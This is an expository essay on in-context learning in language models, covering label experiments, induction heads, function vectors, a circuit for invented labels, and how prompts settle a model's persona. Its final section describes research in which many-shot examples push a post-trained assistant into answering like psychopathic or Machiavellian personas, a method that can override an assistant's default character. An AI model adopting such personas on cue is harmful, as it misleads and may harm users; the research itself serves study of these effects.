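Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second assigned the usual label words at random, so it could reveal the task but not the mapping from inputs to labels. The third consistently replaced each label with an abstract symbol, so models could learn the mapping only from the examples. With random labels, models did better than chance, but accuracy improved little with larger models or more examples.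 With abstract symbols, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also describes recognition and learning as abilities that seem to appear at different model sizes.

This is good evidence that models use the labels in their examples, but weaker evidence that they learn whole tasks. If a model has already learned in training to tell good reviews from bad, the examples only have to show which of the two groups is called "foo". Defenders of the Bayesian account can treat this as another choice between hypotheses, as long as they assume that the task "good reviews are foo" has a prior probability above zero.

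Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at the probabilities models assign as well as their final answers. A wrong label can lower a model's confidence in the right answer without changing its choice, in which case its accuracy stays the same. They found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn novel tasks from context. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences from training, and they didn't give equal weight to all the information in the prompt. So Min and colleagues' result holds for accuracy on familiar tasks, but not as a general account of how models use examples.

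The label experiments by Min, Wei, Pan and their colleagues used models from early 2023 or before. Larger models followed arbitrary labels more readily, which suggests that current models do so more than the ones tested. But post-training may have the opposite effect, and the old results don't show which effect is stronger.

### Unfamiliar tasks on later models

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, began with a formal definition from computational learning theory. A learner sees labelled examples from one source, P, and then has to classify new ones from another, Q. It has learned the task if

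Pr[error on Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for small ε and δ, whatever P and Q are. In words, it must probably make few mistakes, even when the new examples look different from the old ones. This is a demanding standard, because textbook versions of the theory usually draw the training and test examples from the same source.

He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with artificial alphabets, so that the models would have to rely on the prompt instead of their knowledge of language. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether a sequence of moves led through a maze. Prompts contained 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions on the test sets.

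Accuracy rose steadily with more examples and on average peaked at 50 to 100. With enough examples, replacing the words of the instruction with random ones made little or no difference, which is hard to explain if the models were only recognising a task from its description. The order of the examples and the proportion of each label also mattered little once there were enough examples, although earlier researchers had found models sensitive to both.

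But accuracy suffered when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 percent, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. His study excluded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps by default, and newer models have since overtaken all four that he tested. His conclusion therefore applies to one way of using models from 2023 and 2024.

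### What small transformers learn to do

Outsiders cannot check whether a task was in a commercial model's training data, but researchers who train their own small transformers can choose the training tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them. The team trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different chains, then tested them on chains that were not in the training data.

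When K was small, the network stored the K tables in its weights and used the context to identify which chain had produced the sequence. This recognition strategy failed on new chains. When K was large, the network counted which states had followed which in the context and predicted from those counts. Counting works even for chains the network has never seen, but it takes a longer sequence to become accurate. The two strategies used different circuits of attention heads and other components. For intermediate values of K, the network first learned to count but, with more training, switched to recognising memorised chains.

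These results suggest that Xie and colleagues' models may have failed on new concepts because five concepts were too few for a general method to develop. The results also mean that the same architecture can either learn a task or recognise it, depending on how varied its training data is and how long training lasts. GPT-3's training data was extremely varied, which makes general methods plausible, but a network that predicts ten-state sequences is very different from one that writes English.

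A model can know the facts a task requires and still fail to recognise the task. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the right continuation is "Greece" rather than the year it was built. They trained a small transformer on artificial texts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. It learned the facts, but its accuracy was close to zero when it had to infer from example pairs which attribute to give. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it succeeded on the other half too, although the fine-tuning had taught it no facts about them.

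This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, whose models could infer the task without fine-tuning. The difference may be what stayed constant within a training document. In Xie and colleagues' data, the concept that the prompts later tested stayed constant. In Vasudeva and colleagues' data, each document covered different attributes of one subject, so looking for an attribute that several subjects shared had no benefit. Web text contains lists of landmarks and their countries, which may be why GPT-3 could continue such lists without special training.

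Two other recent papers take intermediate positions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes errors in selecting the task from errors in generalising from the examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) studies transformers of many sizes trained on real web text, and supports the view that in-context learning is a kind of algorithm, but with significant limitations.

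### What counts as learning

Under the broadest definition, a model learns whenever its context improves its performance on a task. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" in this neutral sense, and *Nested Learning* (2025) defines it as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. GPT-3 learns in this sense, and so does a model that only recognises that it should translate.

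If learning means acquiring a mapping that the model did not have, the answer depends on the task and the model. Models already have the mappings for translation and general knowledge, so few-shot examples of these tasks don't teach them one. Larger models, at least, do learn arbitrary labels, and the models in Gibson and colleagues' experiments learned new Markov chains. Roish counts as learned if the mapping is the invented forms, but not if it is the type of grammatical rule behind them.

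De Wynter's definition also requires the result to hold when the new cases look different from the examples. By this standard, the models he tested learned only partially. A high few-shot score on a benchmark can't show that a model meets the standard, because the examples and test questions usually come from the same dataset.

Finally, some people would say that learning has to last. By that definition, GPT-3 learns nothing from a prompt, because "foo" no longer means a good review in the next one.

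## How the network uses the examples in its prompt

The experiments with invented labels show that some models can learn from their prompt which labels go with which inputs, but test scores can't show how they do it. To find out, researchers alter individual parts of a network while it processes a prompt and measure how the output changes. They now have a fairly detailed account of how models do a few simple tasks, but all of it comes from models other than GPT-3.

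### Attention heads and the residual stream

An attention head is one of the attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, with its own weights for queries, keys and values. A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it uses, and its values determine what information it takes from them. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads.

Every head adds its output to the vector of the token being updated. So does the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. After layer ℓ, the token's vector is

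h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + outputs of the heads in layer ℓ + output of the MLP in layer ℓ

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 5 added. A circuit is a group of parts that work together in this way. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities.

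Three interventions help establish what a part of the network does. One is ablation, which removes a head's output by replacing it with zeros or with the head's average output over many prompts. Using the average usually disrupts the network less, because zeros can put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then leaves the partner of "clean" for the network to supply. A second prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the pairs no longer show that the task is to give opposites. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second makes "dirty" more likely, that head carries information about the task.

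Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

Researchers have since steered personas in the same way. Any of these interventions can also damage the network, so a good experiment compares the result with ablating random heads or adding a random vector of the same length.

### Induction heads copy what came next

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated text. The team worked at Anthropic and included Askell and several others who had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

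Suppose a text contains "I'm Sarah" and later reaches "I'm" again, and treat "I'm" as one token for simplicity. A head in an early layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so the residual stream at "Sarah" now indicates that "I'm" came first. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the new "I'm" that matches the key at "Sarah". It attends to "Sarah" and raises the logit of that name. The general rule is

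[A] [B] … [A] → [B]

and it works for any A and B, even random tokens that have never appeared together in training. A network with such heads will therefore tend to repeat a name from its prompt by the same operation that continues any other pattern.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They followed 34 networks through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They measured this advantage in nats, where a difference of one nat means a probability about 2.7 times as high. In networks with more than one layer, the advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

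The effect on individual words fits this explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the networks became better at completing "Dursleys", which repeats an earlier name. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had followed "Mrs".

The team also intervened on the networks to test whether induction heads cause the improvement, since the two could appear together without one causing the other. One-layer networks normally can't form induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer to prepare the keys. When the team changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer networks showed the same improvement. In small networks without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the networks' advantage in predicting later tokens over earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads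 in their largest models, and described their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

An induction head would have to do more than repeat exact sequences to explain few-shot learning. The team proposed that some heads match similar tokens instead of identical ones, and found heads that seemed to do so. In Gibson and colleagues' small networks, the counting strategy for unfamiliar Markov chains relied on a statistical version of an induction head in the second layer, which averaged over what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

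### Function vectors

Copying can't complete the list of opposites, because "dirty" does not appear anywhere in the prompt. In 2023, two groups found something that could help to explain such cases: Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. A function vector, or task vector, is a compact representation of a task, which researchers can extract from a network and insert elsewhere. Todd and colleagues' method has four steps:

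1. Run the network on many few-shot prompts for one task and average each head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers in these prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Patch one head's average output into a run on a shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

The sum is the function vector. Adding the vector for opposites to the residual stream can make a model answer with opposites even if its prompt contains no examples of them. The vector supplies the task information that would normally come from the examples.

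Opiełka and colleagues found that this vector also depends on the format of the prompts, so it is not simply the model's concept of "opposite". In tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions were almost unrelated, when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one demonstration, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. A function vector from English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points, while one from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

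Some heads had outputs that were more similar across formats. Vectors made from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. The model therefore contains a more general representation of opposites, but the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot answers are mostly different from these.

#### Which heads matter more

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two sets overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores, so ablating one set could partly disable the other mechanism.

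To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, the pair ablated induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads, and vice versa. With ten examples in the prompt, ablating only the induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

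This doesn't refute what Olsson and colleagues found when they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Predicting later tokens better and answering few-shot questions correctly are different abilities, although researchers have called both in-context learning.

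The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the method selects them for their effect on few-shot answers but selects induction heads for copying random sequences. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select the heads and to test them, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

Induction heads may still have a role in training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the copying done by induction heads is a simpler mechanism from which the network develops the function-vector mechanism, though they had not tested whether preventing the first would prevent the second.

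### How examples add up, and heads that lower the right answer

A few-shot prompt has several examples, and the network has to combine them somehow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector for each example by blocking the final token's attention to all the others. They then tried to reconstruct the function vector v of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

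v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

For prompts with 3, 5 or 10 examples, the sum was close to the real vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model studied, their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples also produced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

The weights depend partly on position. When all examples were clear, the heads attended more to later ones, which may help explain why the order of examples affects the answer. With ten examples, information passing between the examples moved some of this attention back to earlier ones.

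They also depend on how informative an example is. In prompts where two out of three examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, especially when each example's representation could include information from the examples before it. This resembles the Bayesian account, but it doesn't show that the network computes the odds of each task.

Some heads that respond to the examples make the right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models four examples of a hidden rule, such as labelling a pair of numbers "A" if their sum is more than 7 and "B" otherwise. Some heads raised the probability of the correct label and others lowered it. Ablating the opposing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. The largest gain was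 from 54.6 to 61.4 percent on 500 prompts.

With two labels, 54.6 percent is barely better than guessing, so these heads interfered with a task the model could hardly do. The benefit also depended on the method. When Han-yu Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. One group of opposing heads reduced correct answers on one of the number tasks but increased them when the task was to give opposites, so the opposing heads are not simply defective.

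### One prompt with invented labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, connected parts like these into an account of one task from start to finish. They studied three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with prompts like this one:

```
The bus was late and smelled awful -> bar
We had a lovely day at the lake -> foo
The hotel lost our booking -> bar
My sister cooked a wonderful lunch -> foo
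I want my money back ->
```

The correct continuation is "bar", because the last sentence is a complaint. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other label.

#### Storing the examples

When the network reaches the last arrow, the residual stream at each label contains the identity of the label, "foo" or "bar", and the class of the sentence before it, pleasant or unpleasant. The identity comes from the label token itself. About twenty heads in the middle layers, which Gao and Gao call writers, attend from the label back to its sentence and add the class.

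Later heads compute their keys from the example's class and their values from the label's identity, so the labels work like the rows of a small lookup table. Gao and Gao used patching to distinguish the two. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the model's preferred answer flipped, and in Qwen the values at the label tokens in nine upper layers carried 86 percent of the effect. When they kept the labels but replaced one pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one, most of the effect passed through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

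They also patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer at once, which reproduced the exchange perfectly. They point out that this proves nothing about the circuit, because if two prompts differ only at certain tokens, copying all the information other tokens can receive from those positions must give the same result, even in a network with random weights.

#### Looking up the answer

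In Qwen, two heads supply much of the information about the new sentence's class at the last arrow, where the network predicts the label. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then attend to the labels with a matching class, here the two occurrences of "bar", and copy their identity to the arrow. The reader heads' output reaches the logits partly through heads in the last six layers and partly through MLPs. Reader heads resemble induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a repeated token.

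No single reader is essential. Ablating the most important one lowered Qwen's margin by only 0.09 nats, but ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats, about the size of the whole margin on prompts with twelve examples.

#### The gate

Most text contains no examples to follow, so copying a label after every arrow would often be a mistake. The model gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Gao and Gao trace this improvement to a signal that indicates whether any label has occurred twice.

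The signal works through a peculiarity of attention. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so even a head with nothing useful to copy has to attend to something. Reader heads put their unused attention on the first token of the prompt, the attention sink. If a wrong label has score 0, a matching label has score L and the sink has score S, the share of attention on the matching labels is roughly

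m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + e^S)

where N is the number of labels in the examples and n the number that match. Other tokens add a further term to the denominator, left out here. In the example prompt, N is 4 and n is 2. If L is 2 and S is 4, only 21 percent of a reader's attention goes to the two occurrences of "bar". Lowering S by 3.25, which is how much the gate changed the sink's relative score at one of Qwen's readers, raises this to 78 percent.

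In Qwen, sixteen heads in the early layers attend from a label to previous copies of it. Other heads combine the information from these heads and add it to the residual stream at the last arrow, where it lowers the sink's score. Steering confirms that this signal affects answers, but in the model where Gao and Gao measured its route most closely, only a quarter to a third of the effect passed through the readers' queries. They have not fully traced the rest. Llama has a weaker gate. When no label had repeated, Llama gave a label in 67 percent of cases and Qwen in 10 percent.

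To see why a gate might develop, the pair trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. The networks developed no gate when copying always gave the right answer. A gate appeared only when labels that never repeated were useless for predicting the answer, so that training penalised copying them.

#### The brakes and the controls

Qwen also has 24 heads that lower the logit of the most recent label. Ablating these "brakes" nearly tripled the average margin, but the model then tended to predict whichever label came last, because the readers give more weight to recent examples. Heads that reduce the average margin can therefore still make a model less dependent on the order of its examples.

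These are some of the effects in Qwen, with their controls. They come from several sets of prompts, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Change in margin (nats) | Control | Change with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | Sentence of the same class | +0.08 |
| Patching two heads from a run with a new sentence of the other class | −0.53 | Two random heads | Less than 0.05 either way |
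| Ablating 20 readers | −0.74 | 20 random heads | +0.02 |
| Ablating 24 brakes | +1.39 | 24 random heads | +0.22 |
| Adding the gate signal at double strength when no label repeats | +0.78 | Random vector | −0.34 |

At its natural strength, the gate signal raised Qwen's margin by only 0.25 nats, and the confidence interval included zero. Ablating the heads that detect repeated labels lowered Qwen's margin on prompts with repeated labels, but didn't produce the predicted change in behaviour in SmolLM3 or Llama. The gate is therefore the least well-supported part of the account. The evidence that information is stored at the labels and readers retrieve it is stronger and comes from all three models.

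Gao and Gao also tested whether the parts they had identified were sufficient. At the last arrow, they kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from comparable prompts. The margin was higher than in the intact network, partly because many of the replaced heads normally lower it. Keeping 189 random heads instead failed. The full network still processed the rest of the prompt, so the test covers only the step that retrieves the answer from the stored labels.

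#### What the circuit can and can't learn

In this account, the examples supply the labels, but the model must already be able to tell the classes apart. For some classes, the model never learned which label to give, however many examples the prompt contained. These included whether a word has an odd or even number of letters and what its third letter is. The network didn't represent these classes in a usable form at the arrow. When Gao and Gao used steering to add the class to the residual stream, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 percent.

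Gao and Gao also studied why larger models follow flipped labels more readily, as Wei and colleagues had found. They compared prompts that used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels in the normal way with prompts that swapped them. From the two margins, they calculated how strongly the answer followed the examples and how strongly it followed the meaning of the words. In Qwen models with 0.6 billion parameters, the two influences were about equal, at 1.07 nats for the examples and 1.10 for the meaning. At 8 billion parameters, the examples had more influence, at 3.90 nats compared with 2.85 for the meaning. The smallest model already had readers, brakes and a gate, but their combined strength changed with size.

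Post-training made both influences more than 2.5 times as strong in the one assistant they tested, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, but barely changed the ratio between them.

Gao and Gao limit their claims to sorting short sentences into two classes, with one-token labels and at most twelve examples. Apart from the comparisons of size and post-training, the evidence comes from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They don't claim that the circuit explains how models follow instructions, write long texts or choose among many classes. Even on this task, their formula for attention overestimated how much the readers attended to matching labels when the prompt had eighteen examples instead of twelve.

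### Does the network imitate gradient descent?

Another proposal is that the network fits a small model to the examples while it processes the prompt. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues (*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*) and Akyürek and colleagues (*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*) studied transformers on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to numbers. They showed that attention can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression, a fitting method that penalises large weights.

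The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose each example pairs a number xᵢ with a number yᵢ, and the prediction for a new number x is w·x. Start with w = 0 and take one gradient step of size η to reduce half the sum of the squared errors. This gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention head without the exponential function and the normalisation computes the same kind of sum if it uses x as its query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as the matching value. For the examples "1 to 2" and "2 to 4", a step size of 0.2 gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. The value of w is implicit in the activations and is not one of the network's weights.

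This proves that a transformer can perform a gradient step, but not that a language model does so when it reads film reviews. Real attention includes the exponential function, and in ordinary prompts the input and the answer are separate tokens, which an earlier layer would have to combine. The order of the examples also makes no difference to the sum, but it often affects a language model's answers. Adding a dependence on position could fix this mismatch, but would make the computation less like plain gradient descent.

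Gao and Gao found no step in their circuit that resembled a gradient update, and described the process as retrieval. That counts against the proposal for their task, but the two descriptions overlap because the formula above is itself a lookup, in which each stored answer yᵢ counts in proportion to the similarity between xᵢ and x. The additive function vectors that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with both descriptions, since a lookup and a single gradient step both combine examples by addition.

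A second step would make the difference clearer. Gradient descent would calculate the errors that remain after the first step and change w to reduce them, which a simple lookup does not do. Evidence that a language model computes these errors would favour gradient descent.

*Nested Learning* (2025) broadens the idea by describing a whole model as a set of nested optimisation problems, one of which is in-context learning. This description doesn't by itself predict which attention heads a particular prompt will depend on.

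### From these models to GPT-3

None of these studies examined GPT-3. Ablation, patching and steering require access to a network's activations, which outside researchers didn't have because OpenAI sold access to the model without publishing its weights. The largest models studied had 70 to 72 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, and the complete circuit comes from much smaller models.

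Like the models in these studies, GPT-3 is a transformer trained to predict text, so it probably has induction heads and some form of function vector. The importance of these mechanisms is harder to extrapolate because it can change with model size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but in models with a few billion parameters their effects differed.

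## Persona: how a prompt settles who is speaking

The attention heads that retrieve a label from a prompt might also retrieve a name, an opinion or a tone of voice. If so, the way GPT-3 picks up a task could also explain why it had no fixed identity. But people use "identity" in at least four senses when they discuss language models, and Askell's remark is about only one.

### Four things called a model's identity

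Of the weights, the running conversation, the character and the default persona, the weights are the most stable. The same GPT-3 weights produced the text for both Sarah and Bob. A running conversation is one transcript and the computation that extends it. The character is the "I" of the text, with a name and perhaps a view of science. The default persona is the assistant character that a post-trained model presents unless someone requests another.

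| Meaning of "identity" | Same for Sarah's and Bob's prompts? | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | Further training |
| One running conversation | No, there are two | Starting a new chat |
| The character being written | No | The prompt, or text that comes later |
| The default persona | The GPT-3 of 2020 had none | Post-training, or for one conversation a prompt |

Askell's remark is about the character.

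Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that companies spread requests over many identical copies of a model, so the copy that answers a user's second message may not be the one that answered the first. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion users seem to talk to is therefore an illusion, because ten messages may pass through ten data centres and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that identical copies have identical dispositions, and that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one copy. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also places the conversation partner in the thread of the conversation rather than in the hardware or the abstract model. *Are LLMs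 persisting interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably although no single machine holds it.

The dispute matters little for whether a persona stays consistent. Two copies of the same weights compute practically the same probabilities from the same transcript, so moving a chat from Virginia to Texas shouldn't alter the character. Moving it to a different model could, and Shiller notes that a provider might switch to an updated model during a conversation that lasts weeks.

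The difference between a model's weights and the character it writes matters more here. Shiller asks his readers to imagine a job guessing how dialogues between users and a polite chatbot continue. They could become very good at it without taking themselves for the chatbot. In an experiment he describes, researchers trained a model on text about an invented AI called Pangolin, which answers in German even when the question is in English. When they had the model write Pangolin's next line, it wrote in German. Shiller thinks the model only predicted Pangolin's line and did not take itself to be Pangolin.

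Even the word "I" in a chatbot's output is ambiguous. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) quotes a ChatGPT answer according to which "I" sometimes means the particular instance in the conversation and sometimes ChatGPT as a whole.

### One predictor, many authors

In his 2020 essay in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon, but he also suggested that it might be an engine that can drive many agents. In that case, he thought, perhaps we should look for agency or consciousness in the systems it drives.

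Training on prediction favours such an engine. Shiller imagines a model trained on libertarian texts with a few socialist ones mixed in. After "taxation is", it should give "theft" a high probability and "just" a lower one, because allowing for both views predicts the texts better than allowing for only one. He also looked at the fifty most likely continuations of "I think taxation is" in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B, and found a range of views.

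In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, split equally among the three types, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict them. The training data did not include the authors' types.

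Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type author, and 36 percent only an O-type author, close to the proportions in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

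These articles contradict each other, as Sarah's and Bob's texts do, but almost two thirds of them each express a coherent point of view. Andreas concluded that the network can act like one of the articles' authors when it is in the right state, although the network as a whole isn't an agent with something to communicate.

People usually have their opinions before they start writing, whereas the author implied by a language model's text takes shape as the text appears. Andreas gives an example of how one randomly chosen token can change that author. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the next token happens to be "sentient", the model has to continue as somebody who believes in sentient rutabagas, although hardly anyone in its training data does.

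Real text is messier than lists of ten statements, but Andreas found signs of the same process in earlier experiments. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether a film review was favourable with 92 percent accuracy. Holding this unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

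Another experiment used questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. Models answered about 38 percent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and less than 20 percent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the models must have already learned some true answers that they gave only with the professor prompt. That prompt also said the professor wanted to be truthful, so it worked partly as an instruction, and 42 percent of the answers given with it were still wrong.

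### Role play without a chosen role

A company can turn a base model into a chatbot by putting a hidden introduction before the user's first message. The introduction describes a character, usually friendly and helpful, and gives some sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is something this character might say. Shanahan and colleagues call this role play, but they think comparing the model to an actor is misleading in one respect, because an actor has studied a part in advance, while a base model has no fixed part.

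They explain this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot has no object in mind and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive, is smaller than a shoe and belongs in a kitchen. A teaspoon, a cup and a corkscrew all fit. If the user gives up and asks for the solution, the chatbot may name the teaspoon. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name the corkscrew instead.

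Shanahan and colleagues argue that roles work in the same way. The model has what they call a superposition of characters, a probability distribution over all the characters who could have written the text so far. Each new line rules some of them out. The researchers don't claim that these characters exist as separate items inside the network.

The prompt "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science" settles a name and one opinion but leaves Sarah's age, job and sense of humour open. One run may produce a chemistry student and the next a retired teacher. So GPT-3's identity could change between runs even when the prompt stays the same, which adds to Askell's observation.

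The paper doesn't report how often a regenerated answer names a new object, and it focuses on base models. It also mentions a simple remedy, having the model write down its object where the user can't see it. If a reasoning model notes "corkscrew" in its intermediate steps and the note stays in its context, it has an object to stick to. The same should work for a role, since a written description of Sarah leaves less about her undecided.

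### Calculating who is speaking

Xie and colleagues' formula for inferring a task also works for speakers:

p(speaker | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | speaker) × p(speaker)

Suppose a base model has to allow for two kinds of speaker, people who are sceptical of science and people who are not. The sceptic has a prior of 0.3. The prompt opens with a line like Bob's, which a sceptic is 50 times as likely to write as anyone else. The odds are then

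(0.3 / 0.7) × 50 ≈ 21.4

which is a probability of about 0.96. One sentence has nearly settled who is speaking, and the model will mostly continue as a sceptic. Sarah's sentence would settle it the other way just as fast.

Now suppose that post-training has made the sceptic very unlikely as a speaker, with a prior of 0.001. The same line now gives

(0.001 / 0.999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

which is also a probability of about 0.05. A second line of the same strength multiplies the odds by 50 again and brings the probability to 0.71.

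| Prior of the sceptic | After one line | After two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

It takes two lines to overcome the lower prior, assuming the lines are independent evidence. A second line that merely repeats that science is nonsense adds little.

#### A test with yes-or-no questions

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examined whether real models follow a rule of this kind. They showed a model statements, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants, and asked whether it would say them. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions of the same type, each with the answer a certain persona would give. They then measured the probability that the model gave the persona's answer to a new question. Each persona had 1,000 statements, half with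 the answer "yes" and half with "no", so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

The five main personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained assistant with 8 billion parameters that normally doesn't answer like any of these personas.

In each case, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve. The first examples changed little, then the probability rose steeply, and finally it levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues describe this with an equation for the logarithm of the odds:

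log (p(persona) / p(not persona)) = b + γN^(1−δ)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of an example, and δ is the discount on later examples. If δ is zero, every example counts in full and the equation is the same as the calculation above. If δ is greater than zero, each example adds less than the one before, following a power law.

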